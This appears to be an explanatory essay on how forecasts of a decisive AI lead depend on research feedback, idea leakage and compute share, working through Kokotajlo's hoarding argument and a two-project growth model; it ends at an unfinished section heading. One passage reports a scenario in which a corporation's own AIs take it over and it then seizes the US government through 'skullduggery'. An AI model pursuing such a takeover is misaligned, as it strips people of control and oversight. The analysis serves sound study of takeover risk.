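# How forecasts of a decisive AI lead depend on feedback strength, leakage and compute share

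## What a decisive lead is and which parameters decide whether it lasts

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence so large that the company or country holding it could overpower all the others before any of them caught up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, decisive strategic advantage, in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single AI project might come to dictate the future. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to his chapter on this question, summarises him as saying that a project has this advantage when its technology and other assets suffice for "complete world domination", which happens if its capability gets far enough ahead of everyone else's. The term covers only what an actor is able to do. Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too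 cautious or too ethical to try to take over, or might try and fail.

Forecasters who agree that AI will speed up AI research can still disagree about whether the outcome will be unipolar, with one actor far ahead of all others, or multipolar, with several actors of comparable strength. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the strongest unipolar view, in which whoever automates AI research first turns even a small head start into a lead that nobody can close. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive strategic advantage may require a very substantial lead, for instance one large enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that such a lead may be hard to establish in practice. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that a state could turn a modest lead in military research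 into a decisive one, but that the spread of technology to others could help preserve checks on power.

Two forecasters can disagree about whether an early AI lead will last without either making a mistake in reasoning. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, built a single model in which an early lead fades under some inputs and compounds into extreme dominance under others. The main disputed inputs are how strongly AI speeds up AI research, how fast ideas leak to followers, how much compute the followers have, and how much parallel research duplicates work.

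### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

Most forecasts that end in a single winner involve a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues describe this as two steps. AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training algorithms, data and the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run.

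Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which robots build more of them. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new frontier model takes about three months while building a chip factory takes years. Forethought expects a software-only explosion to favour the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also gain power because they hold part of the supply chain.

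Forecasters combine progress in chips and software into one measure called effective compute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes as compute adjusted for software and algorithmic progress. It equals physical compute (the calculations that the chips perform) multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A laboratory that finds a way to train the same model with half the calculations has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

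All of these forecasts are conditional on automated AI research. Chan and colleagues ask what happens after full automation, which has not arrived. They cite Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, and they note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do. Sytsma goes further and assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can replace human labour in every task and that its owners can deploy reliably. Forethought sets aside regulation and war. So if a model gives, for example, a 50% chance of a single winner, that figure applies only if the automation has already happened and nobody has stopped it.

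### The four parameters

**Returns to software research (r)** measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For example, a workshop that makes its own tools has r above 1 if doubling all the hours ever spent on toolmaking more than doubles the speed of the tools. Each round of improvement then takes less time than the one before. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that can run on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore take r = 1 as the dividing line. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

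If two identical projects follow the same course some months apart and nothing leaks between them, the leader pulls away in relative terms when r is above 1, because it is always at a faster stage of the course. When r is below 1, the leader slows down first and the follower gains on it.

**The parallelisation exponent (λ)** describes how research output scales with simultaneous effort. Ten people looking for a lost key in one room don't find it ten times as fast, because they search some of the same places. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the output, a shortfall called the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the output, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's research effort still gets half the leader's output.

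λ also enters r, which equals λ divided by the difficulty exponent (β), a measure of how quickly further software gains get harder to find. A heavy penalty thus hurts the leader twice if β stays put, since it weakens the feedback loop and also devalues the leader's greater resources. A forecaster who instead holds r fixed while lowering λ has quietly lowered β as well, and only the second effect remains.

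**The leakage rate (δ)** is the share of the software gap that closes each year because the leader's ideas reach the follower through publications, departing staff, spies or hackers. If δ is 0.5, leakage closes half of the gap in a year.

Sytsma's RAND model combines leakage (diffusion to the follower) with any self-improvement by the leader in a single gap feedback term, the yearly rate at which a technology gap widens (positive) or closes (negative) on its own. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. Sytsma writes the term as λ with a subscript x, and it is unrelated to the parallelisation exponent.

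**The follower compute share (c)** is the follower's research compute as a fraction of the leader's. Compute doesn't leak as ideas do, so a follower with all the leader's ideas but only 30% of its compute still does less research. The share can exceed 1, because the "follower" can be the rest of the world combined. This was the main objection to Bostrom from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissenting note for Grace's guide. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technological edge outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity.

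How much a chip shortage slows AI research also depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output, just as a kitchen with thirty cooks and two stoves serves no more dinners after hiring ten more cooks.

### Three units for one lead

A statement that one project is "ahead" can refer to time, to capability or to money, and these can move in opposite directions.

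The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. Kokotajlo compares two projects that do not share ideas to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one entered the ramp three seconds before the other, it is still three seconds ahead at the top, although the distance between them has grown. A lead in effective compute corresponds to that distance, but forecasters usually express it as the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's.

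A lead measured in months can be converted into a ratio of effective compute using the speed of progress. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead while effective compute doubles once a year. The lead is then one doubling, a factor of 2. Later, automated research has raised the pace to twelve doublings a year, and the follower, helped by leaks, has narrowed the gap to 3 months. Those 3 months contain three doublings, a factor of 8. The lead has shrunk by three quarters in calendar time, but the ratio has grown fourfold. At the faster pace, any lead longer than one month is a larger ratio than the original 12-month lead, and a lead that had stayed at 12 months would be a factor of 4,096.

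It is unsettled whether the lead needed for world domination should be measured in clock time or as a ratio. Kokotajlo guesses that a 30-year technological lead was not enough for most of history but became enough during and after the industrial revolution. He guesses that 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in an AI transition ten to a hundred times faster than that revolution. If the time needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, the ratio is the better measure of power. In the discussion under his review, he acknowledged that there is probably a better way to measure the advantage. Clock time still matters somewhat, because it is how long the leader has to act before the follower has everything the leader has today, including defences.

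The third unit for measuring a lead is income. Sytsma measures the gap between two blocs in output per head, and calls it a decisive economic advantage when economic feedbacks widen an initial lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. In practice, the study counts a lead as decisive at a 100-fold income gap. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* instead examines whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, so a widening income ratio requires either different growth rates or growth that itself speeds up.

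Income also depends on how widely firms deploy AI and how much capital they have, so it does not necessarily rise with capability. In a short account of the RAND study, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model of January 2025 appeared to match American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment and data centres.

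### How a sensitivity analysis works, and what its ranges do

Since nobody knows the parameters well, a sensitivity analysis changes them to see whether the forecast changes. The simplest version varies one parameter at a time. Sytsma, for example, lowered capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 and found that the proportion of runs ending in a decisive economic advantage moved by less than one percentage point, so disagreement about that parameter matters little to this forecast. However, this method misses the effects of combinations. In the same model, a technology gap and a deployment gap that would each close on their own can widen together when better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI.

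Monte Carlo simulation draws random values for all uncertain parameters at once, repeats this many times, and counts how the runs end. Sytsma ran 4,000 parameter combinations, and between 40% and 60% of them reached the 100-fold mark, depending on the assumed head start and on how quickly capital adjusts. These percentages are shares of the sampled combinations, not probabilities of a single winner, and Sytsma warns that the results are not calibrated forecasts.

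The gap feedback term shows how much the sampling matters. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the choice of range alone makes it positive in 62.5% of draws. The upper end rests on several assumptions, including that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up survives as a lasting gap after diffusion and imitation. If a tenth survives instead, the same calculation gives an upper end of about 0.2, and the term is positive in only 40% of draws. Sytsma also drew the parameters independently of one another, so the sample includes leaders who keep their technology to themselves and still earn the most from it, even though Kokotajlo lists lost sales among the costs of hoarding.

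Forecasts that use the same range for r can still differ on how likely r is to exceed 1, the point above which progress accelerates. Forethought estimates r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A uniform distribution over that range, the kind Sytsma used, gives an 81% chance that r is above 1. A log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal ratios and which Forethought used in its Monte Carlo simulation, gives 58%. Forethought's overall judgement of the odds was about 50%.

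A threshold search finds the parameter value at which the outcome flips, such as r = 1. It needs no probability distribution, and the threshold stays the same whatever range the forecaster finds plausible. Which side of the threshold the true value lies on is still an empirical question, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r does not settle it because it includes values on both sides of 1.

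## Early arguments about hoarded and leaked ideas

Christiano's objection that a small group cannot outpace everyone else combined is strongest if AI improves gradually, because many projects would then be improving at once. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to answer it while granting Christiano's assumption that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

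Christiano (2018) argued for the opposing view in *Takeoff speeds*. He claimed that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of a thing first, and that AI slightly worse than very powerful AI would already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Weaker AI would then have transformed the world before anyone got close to a decisive advantage. He thought history mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Many people concluded that the front-runner would always face rivals only slightly behind it, who could form a coalition against it.

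### The 2019 argument

Kokotajlo begins with military history. He borrows the Elo ratings of chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and claims that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. He guesses that Germany in 1939 had about that advantage over the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concludes that if one great power had been 30 years ahead of the others, it could have conquered them.

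This step has the weakest support, and he says he is no historian. Newer ships beat older ones, but conquering the world also takes fuel, spare parts and occupying troops. The Germany of 1939 would have found little of the fuel it needed in the Europe of 1910. After 2001, the United States fought opponents in Afghanistan whose serious weapons mostly dated from the 1980s, and still suffered a political defeat.

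He then divides those 30 years by the speed-up to get the lead he thinks would be enough in an AI transition, 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that size are common among technology projects today, so the remaining question is whether a project could keep one.

Here he answers the "rest of the world combined" objection with a simple model. Each project finds ideas, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose ten equal projects each find 100 ideas a year, and nine of them publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. Although the nine together find nine times as many ideas as the hoarder, after a year the hoarder can use 1,000 new ideas and each of the others only 900. A project can therefore get ahead of every other project by hoarding more than any of them does, without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. If ideas also speed up research,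 the gap widens by itself.

The trick fails if the nine share their ideas with one another but not with the tenth, which then has 100 new ideas while each of them has 900. Kokotajlo replies that such a coalition would be hard to form, since AI progress depends on rare talented people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might gain the decisive advantage. This reply is only partly convincing, because power held by nine projects is much less concentrated than power held by one, even if few people control the coalition, as he expects.

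A project that hoards its ideas must also limit leaks and find money. He claims that when innovation becomes 10 to 100 times more frequent, the rate of leaks and successful spying will be "only a bit higher" than today, because people will still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. He adds that AI might make spying easier or harder and that he isn't particularly confident. His example is the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project. DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered, and he expected that a leading project could run on such funding for about five years. That is harder to believe in a fast-growing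 economy, where rivals who sell their technology can reinvest much larger revenues.

Kokotajlo illustrates this with a scenario in which the leading AI companies "go quiet", the front-runner starts one year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. By his own conversion, the figure should be 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster than it was then.

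### The mistake he found

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and withdrew the step in his earlier argument about keeping a lead. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

If every project hoards all its ideas, his old conclusion partly holds, because the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, like the first of his two cars on the ramp. But he thought it more realistic that a leader would find perhaps 10% of its new ideas in-house and take the rest from public discoveries. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies nine tenths of the leader's acceleration.

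Suppose the leader can use 10,000 ideas and its closest rival 9,000, so the lead is 1,000 ideas, or about one year of progress. Each year 900 new public ideas reach both of them, and both hoard the ideas they find themselves. The leader finds 100 a year. The rival is equally good at research but has fewer ideas to work with, so it finds 90. After a year the leader has 11,000 ideas and the rival 9,990, so the lead is 1,010. The leader's stock has grown by 10%, but its lead has grown by only 1%.

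If this continues with the same 10% share until the leader has ten times as many ideas and research runs ten times as fast, the lead grows to about 1,300 ideas. But 10,000 new ideas now arrive each year, so the rival is only about seven weeks behind. When research runs a hundred times as fast, the lead is about 1,600 ideas, or six days. The lead also shrinks as a ratio, from 11% more ideas than the rival at the start to about 1% more after the tenfold speed-up.

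So a leader that produces only a small part of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through a soft takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo told a commenter who defended the old post that its core claim, that a decisive advantage is possible, was still true. But the argument for it now supported something close to the opposite conclusion.

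### What share of progress the leader must make itself

How far the lead shrinks depends on the share of new ideas the leader finds in-house. In every case in the table, the leader starts with a one-year lead and faces an equally capable rival that also hoards ideas. Growth compounds continuously, and the figures are rounded.

| Share of the leader's new ideas found in-house | Lead when research is 10 times faster | Lead when research is 100 times faster |
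|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300 ideas, 7 weeks | 1,600 ideas, 6 days |
| 30% | 2,000 ideas, 2.5 months | 4,000 ideas, 2 weeks |
| 50% | 3,200 ideas, 4 months | 10,000 ideas, 5 weeks |
| 90% | 8,000 ideas, 9.5 months | 63,000 ideas, 7.5 months |
| 100% | 10,000 ideas, 1 year | 100,000 ideas, 1 year |

Against an equally capable rival, then, the clock-time lead holds only if the leader gets nothing from outside. Against a weaker rival, the leader can get some ideas from outside and still keep its lead. To stay one year ahead in the example, the leader's 1,000-idea lead has to grow by 10% a year, the same rate as its stock, so it must find 100 more ideas each year than the rival does. A leader with a 10% in-house share finds exactly 100, so it keeps its lead only if the rival finds nothing. A leader with a 30% share finds 300 and can keep its lead against a rival that finds 200. The in-house share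 is therefore a poor guide to whether the lead will last unless we also know how much research the rival can do.

Kokotajlo's argument didn't depend on the lead holding in clock time, though. On his 2019 reasoning, a decisive advantage always requires a lead of 30 years of progress at the old pace, which is 30,000 ideas in the example. A project that starts three years ahead has a lead of 3,000 ideas and must multiply it by ten. Against an equally capable rival, it needs a 100% in-house share to do that by the time research is ten times faster, or a 50% share by the time research is a hundred times faster. A project that starts one year ahead needs about 74% in the hundredfold case, and no share is enough in the tenfold case.

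These thresholds make one of his remaining hopes look optimistic. In the review he guessed that a corporation making 30% of the strategically relevant research progress at the beginning of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. With a constant 30% share, a three-year start and a hundredfold speed-up, its lead would be about 12,000 ideas, well under half of the 30,000 benchmark. His guess could still be right if rivals are weaker, if the corporation's share rises as its lead grows, or if a lead of much less than 30 years is enough. The shortfall could also be larger, because the benchmark treats an idea as equally valuable whether a project already has ten thousand others or a million. Kokotajlo suggested testing whether power follows the number of ideas by checking whether the years of lead needed for dominance have fallen in step with the rise in ideas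 per year, but he had no data on this.

He also reported Christiano's concession that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerates. Christiano doubted that smaller entities such as companies could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that small entities often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a corporation that took over the US government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", probably after its own AIs had taken over the corporation. That route requires far less than a lead over the whole world, so calculations about hoarded ideas don't show whether it would work.

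### If later ideas are harder to find

One reader of the review asked what happens if advanced ideas take more time and resources to discover than early ones. Kokotajlo replied that he believed they do but hadn't tried to model it, and that it probably didn't conflict strongly with his model.

The example supports him on the main point. Suppose that having ten times as many ideas makes research only about three times as fast, because the remaining ideas are harder. With a 10% in-house share, the lead barely grows, from 1,000 ideas to about 1,120. But only about 3,200 new ideas arrive each year, so the lead equals about four months of progress instead of seven weeks. The lead shrinks more slowly in clock time because harder ideas slow general progress. Each month of lead also represents less progress, since at three times the old pace, 30 industrial-era years of progress take more than nine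 years. If every project hoards everything, two identical projects stay the same time apart however hard the ideas become, though the gap in ideas grows more slowly.

The reader was more interested in unevenness. Each capability has its own easy early ideas, so a project that starts on a neglected capability could make a burst of progress and gain a "tall" advantage, meaning an overwhelming lead in one important capability, without a "broad" advantage across many. Kokotajlo thought taking over the world probably requires many capabilities, in which case the bursts might average out across projects, but he wasn't sure. Nuclear weapons suggest that one capability can sometimes be enough.

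### Whether copying speeds up with research

The worked examples contain no leaks. Kokotajlo claimed in 2019 that leaks would stay at human speed, meaning that the leakage rate (δ), the share of the gap that closes each calendar year, would stay near its present level while research accelerates. If so, the leader can protect its hoard, but public progress still shrinks the lead, measured in time, that the hoard provides. In the discussion under the review, he said that slow leaks would definitely help the leader, but that it was unclear whether they would help enough to overcome this automatic shrinkage.

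He defended the claim again in August 2025, in the discussion of Forethought's post on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product and learn to make it. He added that leaks would fall once AI systems had replaced the people who know the secrets. Tom Davidson, who wrote the post, agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought companies spread more technology by selling and publishing than they lose to spies. Davidson also asked why copying should speed up less than inventing, since a copier starts with clues.

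Kokotajlo and Davidson had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was picturing human engineers facing a superintelligent leader, while Davidson assumed that the followers had strong AI as well. Kokotajlo accepted that countries with their own superintelligent workforce might copy almost 100 times faster. Davidson accepted that a six-month lag could be too much to make up during a very fast software intelligence explosion, when he estimated it would mean a roughly millionfold gap in effective compute. He expected followers to have about equally good AI once the explosion slowed down, which might leave them time to catch up if building up robots and factories would still take years.

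Their agreement implies that the leakage rate depends on the size of the lead. A follower that is slightly behind has AI good enough to copy quickly, so it closes the gap, while a follower that is far behind copies too slowly to keep up and falls further back.

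## A two-project growth model and the point at which a lead starts to widen

A model needs both leakage and a feedback loop to show whether leaks can hold back a leader whose research keeps speeding up. The simplest way to build such a model is to add a second project to the growth equation that many recent models of a software takeoff start from.

### The law of motion for one project

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets it out in roughly this form:

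dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, k is a constant for how productive they are, λ is the parallelisation exponent and β is the difficulty exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers never changes, growth slows as technology improves. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. Jones argued that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially too.

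Takeoff models let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and hand the research to AI. The amount of research labour is then the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives the growth rate of software, g:

g = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software efficiency now doubles the number of automated researchers, which multiplies growth by 2^λ, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides growth by 2^β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth becomes 7% faster with every doubling. With the same λ and β = 0.67, it becomes about 5% slower. Growth on a fixed stock of chips therefore accelerates exactly when λ is larger than β, which is the same condition as r above 1. (Forethought's paper uses r for 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the first example, where λ/β is 1.2. Both versions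 cross 1 at the same point.) Whether real research meets this condition is an empirical question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judged from a rough calculation that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

A gain of 7% per doubling is weak feedback. For this feedback alone to quadruple the growth rate, software would have to double twenty times, a millionfold improvement. In this model, most of the early speed of a fast takeoff comes from the initial automation of research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With λ = 0.6, ten times the research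 effort immediately makes progress four times as fast.

The same 2025 paper puts the doubling time of AI software efficiency at about six months, midway between an estimate of eight months for training language models and one of roughly four months for running them. The eight-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and the four-month figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware. A six-month doubling time means g is about 1.4 a year, since one doubling a year corresponds to a g of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The calculations below use 1.4 as the speed "today" and four times that, 5.6 or about eight doublings a year, as the speed "after automation".

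### Adding a follower

The two-project version that follows is an illustration with round numbers. It is not a published model, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose both projects have automated their research, and that λ, β and k are the same for both. The leader has research compute C and the follower has c times as much. Let x be the logarithm of the leader's software efficiency divided by the follower's, so that each doubling of the lead adds 0.69 to x. Then:

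dx/dt = g − c^λ · g · e^(−(λ−β)x) − δx

The first term is the leader's growth. The second is the follower's growth from its own research, which is the leader's rate reduced for the follower's smaller compute (c^λ) and adjusted for its worse software (the exponential). Worse software slows the follower down when λ exceeds β, but speeds it up when β is larger, because the follower's remaining ideas are easier to find. The last term is leakage.

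In this model, leakage shrinks the logarithm of the lead, so halving this logarithmic gap turns a 16-fold lead (four doublings) into a 4-fold lead (two doublings). For the gap to halve every year, δ must be 0.69, because leakage acts continuously on a gap that is already shrinking. A δ of 0.5 would close only 39% of the gap in a year.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, used a closely related equation to ask how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. Gan's follower advances through its own research plus diffusion that closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which halves the gap in about six and a half months. Gan calibrated this illustrative rate to a follower that is six months behind and would take twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped.

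Catching up takes twelve months, longer than the six-month lag, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but near the end there is little left to copy. The follower then has to rely on its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Under the model's square-root rule for research compute, a laboratory with less than 2% of the leader's compute could match that pace. When Gan kept the six-month lag but gave the follower equal compute and no diffusion, the follower caught up in 4.4 months. The threat from a follower therefore depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research, as well as on how far behind it is.

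In Gan's model, as in this one, leakage alone never fully closes the gap. If the leader advances at a steady pace ν and the follower's own research at pace a, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. The leader eventually loses its lead if ν is less than a, but keeps some lead if ν is greater, however much it leaks. The illustration behaves the same way when r = 1. Other values of r give no such simple formula, but one can still solve for the resting gap, at which leakage exactly offsets the leader's faster research.

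### The speed at which feedback beats leakage

The effects of feedback and leakage are easiest to compare when the two projects have equal compute, because then they differ only in software. Suppose the leader is 10% ahead, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.69. The follower has about 10% fewer automated researchers but slightly easier problems, so it grows 1% more slowly than the leader. At today's growth rate of g = 1.4, this difference widens x by 0.014 a year, while leakage narrows it by 0.069, so the lead shrinks. At g = 5.6, feedback adds 0.056 a year and the lead still shrinks, but slowly. At g = 14, feedback adds 0.14 a year and the lead widens.

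For small gaps and equal compute, then, the lead widens only if

(λ − β) · g > δ

The left side grows with the speed of research, but the right side doesn't if leaks stay at human speed. Leakage can therefore outweigh feedback today and be outweighed by it later, even if secrecy, r and everyone's skill stay the same. The model predicts that leads fade when growth is slow, so a historical record in which every lead faded is weak evidence about fast growth.

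The speed of software progress at which a lead starts to widen depends heavily on r. If leakage alone would halve the gap each year, the threshold is 1/(λ − β) software doublings a year. With λ = 0.6, that is ten doublings a year for r = 1.2, five times today's pace of two. The threshold falls to 3.3 for r = 2 and to 2.3 for r = 3.6, the top of the range Forethought gave. If r is 1 or less, the lead does not widen at any speed.

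Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether copying speeds up in step with inventing. If it does, δ is a fixed multiple of g, the speed cancels out of the inequality, and a lead that fades today keeps fading at any speed. With the numbers above, δ is about half of g today, while λ − β is only 0.1, so the lead over that follower would keep fading however much progress accelerated.

In this special case, Sytsma's gap feedback term corresponds to (λ − β)g − δ. This expression is −0.55 at today's speed and −0.13 at g = 5.6, whereas the RAND model keeps the term constant throughout a run.

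If two projects start with equal software, the one with more compute grows faster, so some gap opens at any speed. Speed determines how wide that gap becomes and whether an existing lead grows or shrinks. If the leader has a 16-fold software advantage and the follower has a fifth of its compute, the gap narrows at two doublings a year and widens above four. That threshold rises to 5.5 doublings a year if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 11.5 if it has as much as the leader.

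### A worked snapshot

With g held fixed, the snapshot gives the size at which the gap x stops changing. It starts from λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (so r = 1.2), c = 0.2 and leakage that would by itself halve the gap each year. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute and equally good software would do c^λ = 38% as much research. At x = 1.35, its worse software lowers this to 33%. If g = 1.4, the leader's advantage is therefore 67% of 1.4, or 0.93 a year. Leakage also removes 0.93 a year at that gap, so the gap stays at 1.35, a lead of about 4 times. Both projects then grow at 1.4 a year, and the follower needs 1.35/1.4 years, about 12 months, to reach the leader's present position.

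At g = 5.6, the same steps give x = 6.47. The leader's software is about 650 times as efficient, but the clock-time lead is only 14 months. Quadrupling the speed multiplies the efficiency ratio more than a hundredfold and lengthens the clock-time lead by two months.

The clock-time lead has little room to grow because its steady-state value cannot exceed 1/δ, however fast research becomes or however large the compute advantage. That limit is 17 months when the gap halves yearly. The ratio has no such limit. This leader's clock-time lead falls in the middle of the 0.3 to 3 year range that Kokotajlo guessed would be enough for a decisive advantage, and it was already there at today's research speed.

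The table starts from these values and changes one input at a time, except in its last row.

| Inputs | Resting gap at g = 1.4 | Resting gap at g = 5.6 | Clock-time lead at g = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 times | 650 times | 14 months |
| δ doubled to 1.39 | 1.9 times | 18 times | 6 months |
| r cut to 0.9 (β raised to 0.67) | 3.3 times | 57 times | 9 months |
| c raised to 0.5 | 2.2 times | 120 times | 10 months |
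| c raised to 1 | gap closes | gap closes | none |
| δ doubled, r = 0.9 and c = 0.5 together | 1.4 times | 3 times | 2.5 months |

At today's speed, disagreements about these inputs hardly matter. Every row gives a gap of 4 times or less, so a forecaster who had all the parameters wrong would still describe the present fairly well. At four times the speed, the same disagreements produce gaps ranging from 650 times to none at all, because the inputs act on the logarithm of the gap, and small errors in a logarithm become large errors in a ratio. For example, rounding δ from 0.693 to 0.69 raises the 650 to about 670.

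The table is not a ranking, because its steps differ in size. It does show that r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large lead. With r = 0.9, feedback works against the leader, but its software is still 57 times as efficient as the other project's because it has five times the compute and research runs fast. With r = 1.2 and equal compute, the lead disappears because eight doublings a year is below the threshold of ten. In this example, the 650-fold gap comes mostly from the compute share. Setting r to exactly 1, with λ unchanged, removes the feedback and still leaves a gap of about 150-fold.

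Gan's results from varying one factor at a time also suggest caution about ranking the factors. Starting from a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research speed or diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 0.6 months. The effects differ for larger changes. Halving diffusion adds about 3 months, while a 25% cut in the follower's own research speed adds 1.5.

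### How λ acts twice

In the table, r falls because β rises. A forecaster could also get r = 0.9 by keeping β at 0.5 and lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.45, which assumes a heavier parallelisation penalty. At g = 5.6, the resting gap is then 31 times instead of 57, even though r is the same.

The difference comes from the follower's compute share. A fifth of the compute yields 38% of the research output at λ = 0.6 and 48% at λ = 0.45. The heavier penalty would reduce the gap from 650 times to about 72 if it only weakened the feedback loop, and to about 370 if it only made the follower's compute share matter less. The two effects together reduce it to 31.

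This matters because λ is poorly known. Davidson's median estimate is about 0.4, but he says that little evidence pins it down and that there may be some for values as low as 0.2. With λ = 0.4 and β still at 0.5, r drops to 0.8 and the gap to 13 times. But a forecaster who lowers λ may well want to keep r at 1.2, which means lowering β to 0.33. The gap is then about 160 times, twelve times as large as with β at 0.5. Even with r unchanged, the feedback loop is somewhat weaker, since λ − β falls from 0.1 to 0.067, and the widening threshold for equal compute rises from ten doublings a year to fifteen.

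Holding r fixed is often the better choice. Under Jones's equation with steady growth, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input, and λ cancels out. Someone who estimates r from past growth and then revises λ therefore has to revise β in the same direction. Davidson thinks a lower λ makes a software explosion a little more likely. He argues that it reduces the effective past growth in human researchers by more than it reduces the gains from better AI, because some of those gains come as faster thinking.

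A third consequence of a low λ is slower growth after automation, which the snapshot does not show because it fixes g at 5.6 for every λ. If that value of g comes from a tenfold increase in research effort, the same increase with λ at 0.4 would multiply progress by only 2.5. Growth would then be 3.5 a year, and the gap would settle at 6 times with β at 0.5, or 18 times with r at 1.2.

Part of this reverses when the follower has more compute than the leader. Suppose the rest of the world has five times the leader's compute and, against Kokotajlo's expectation, pools its research. To grow as fast as everyone else combined, the leader needs software that is 5^(r/(r−1)) times as efficient. At r = 1.2 the exponent is 6, so the leader's software must be about 16,000 times as efficient, even before any leakage. This happens to be close to the 10,000-fold jump in productivity that Christiano thought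 a small team would need. At r = 2 the required advantage is only 25 times. This condition doesn't depend on λ, so with r fixed a heavier penalty doesn't move the break-even point. It only slows how fast the rest of the world gains on a leader below that point.

### Growth that changes, and leakage that isn't a fixed share

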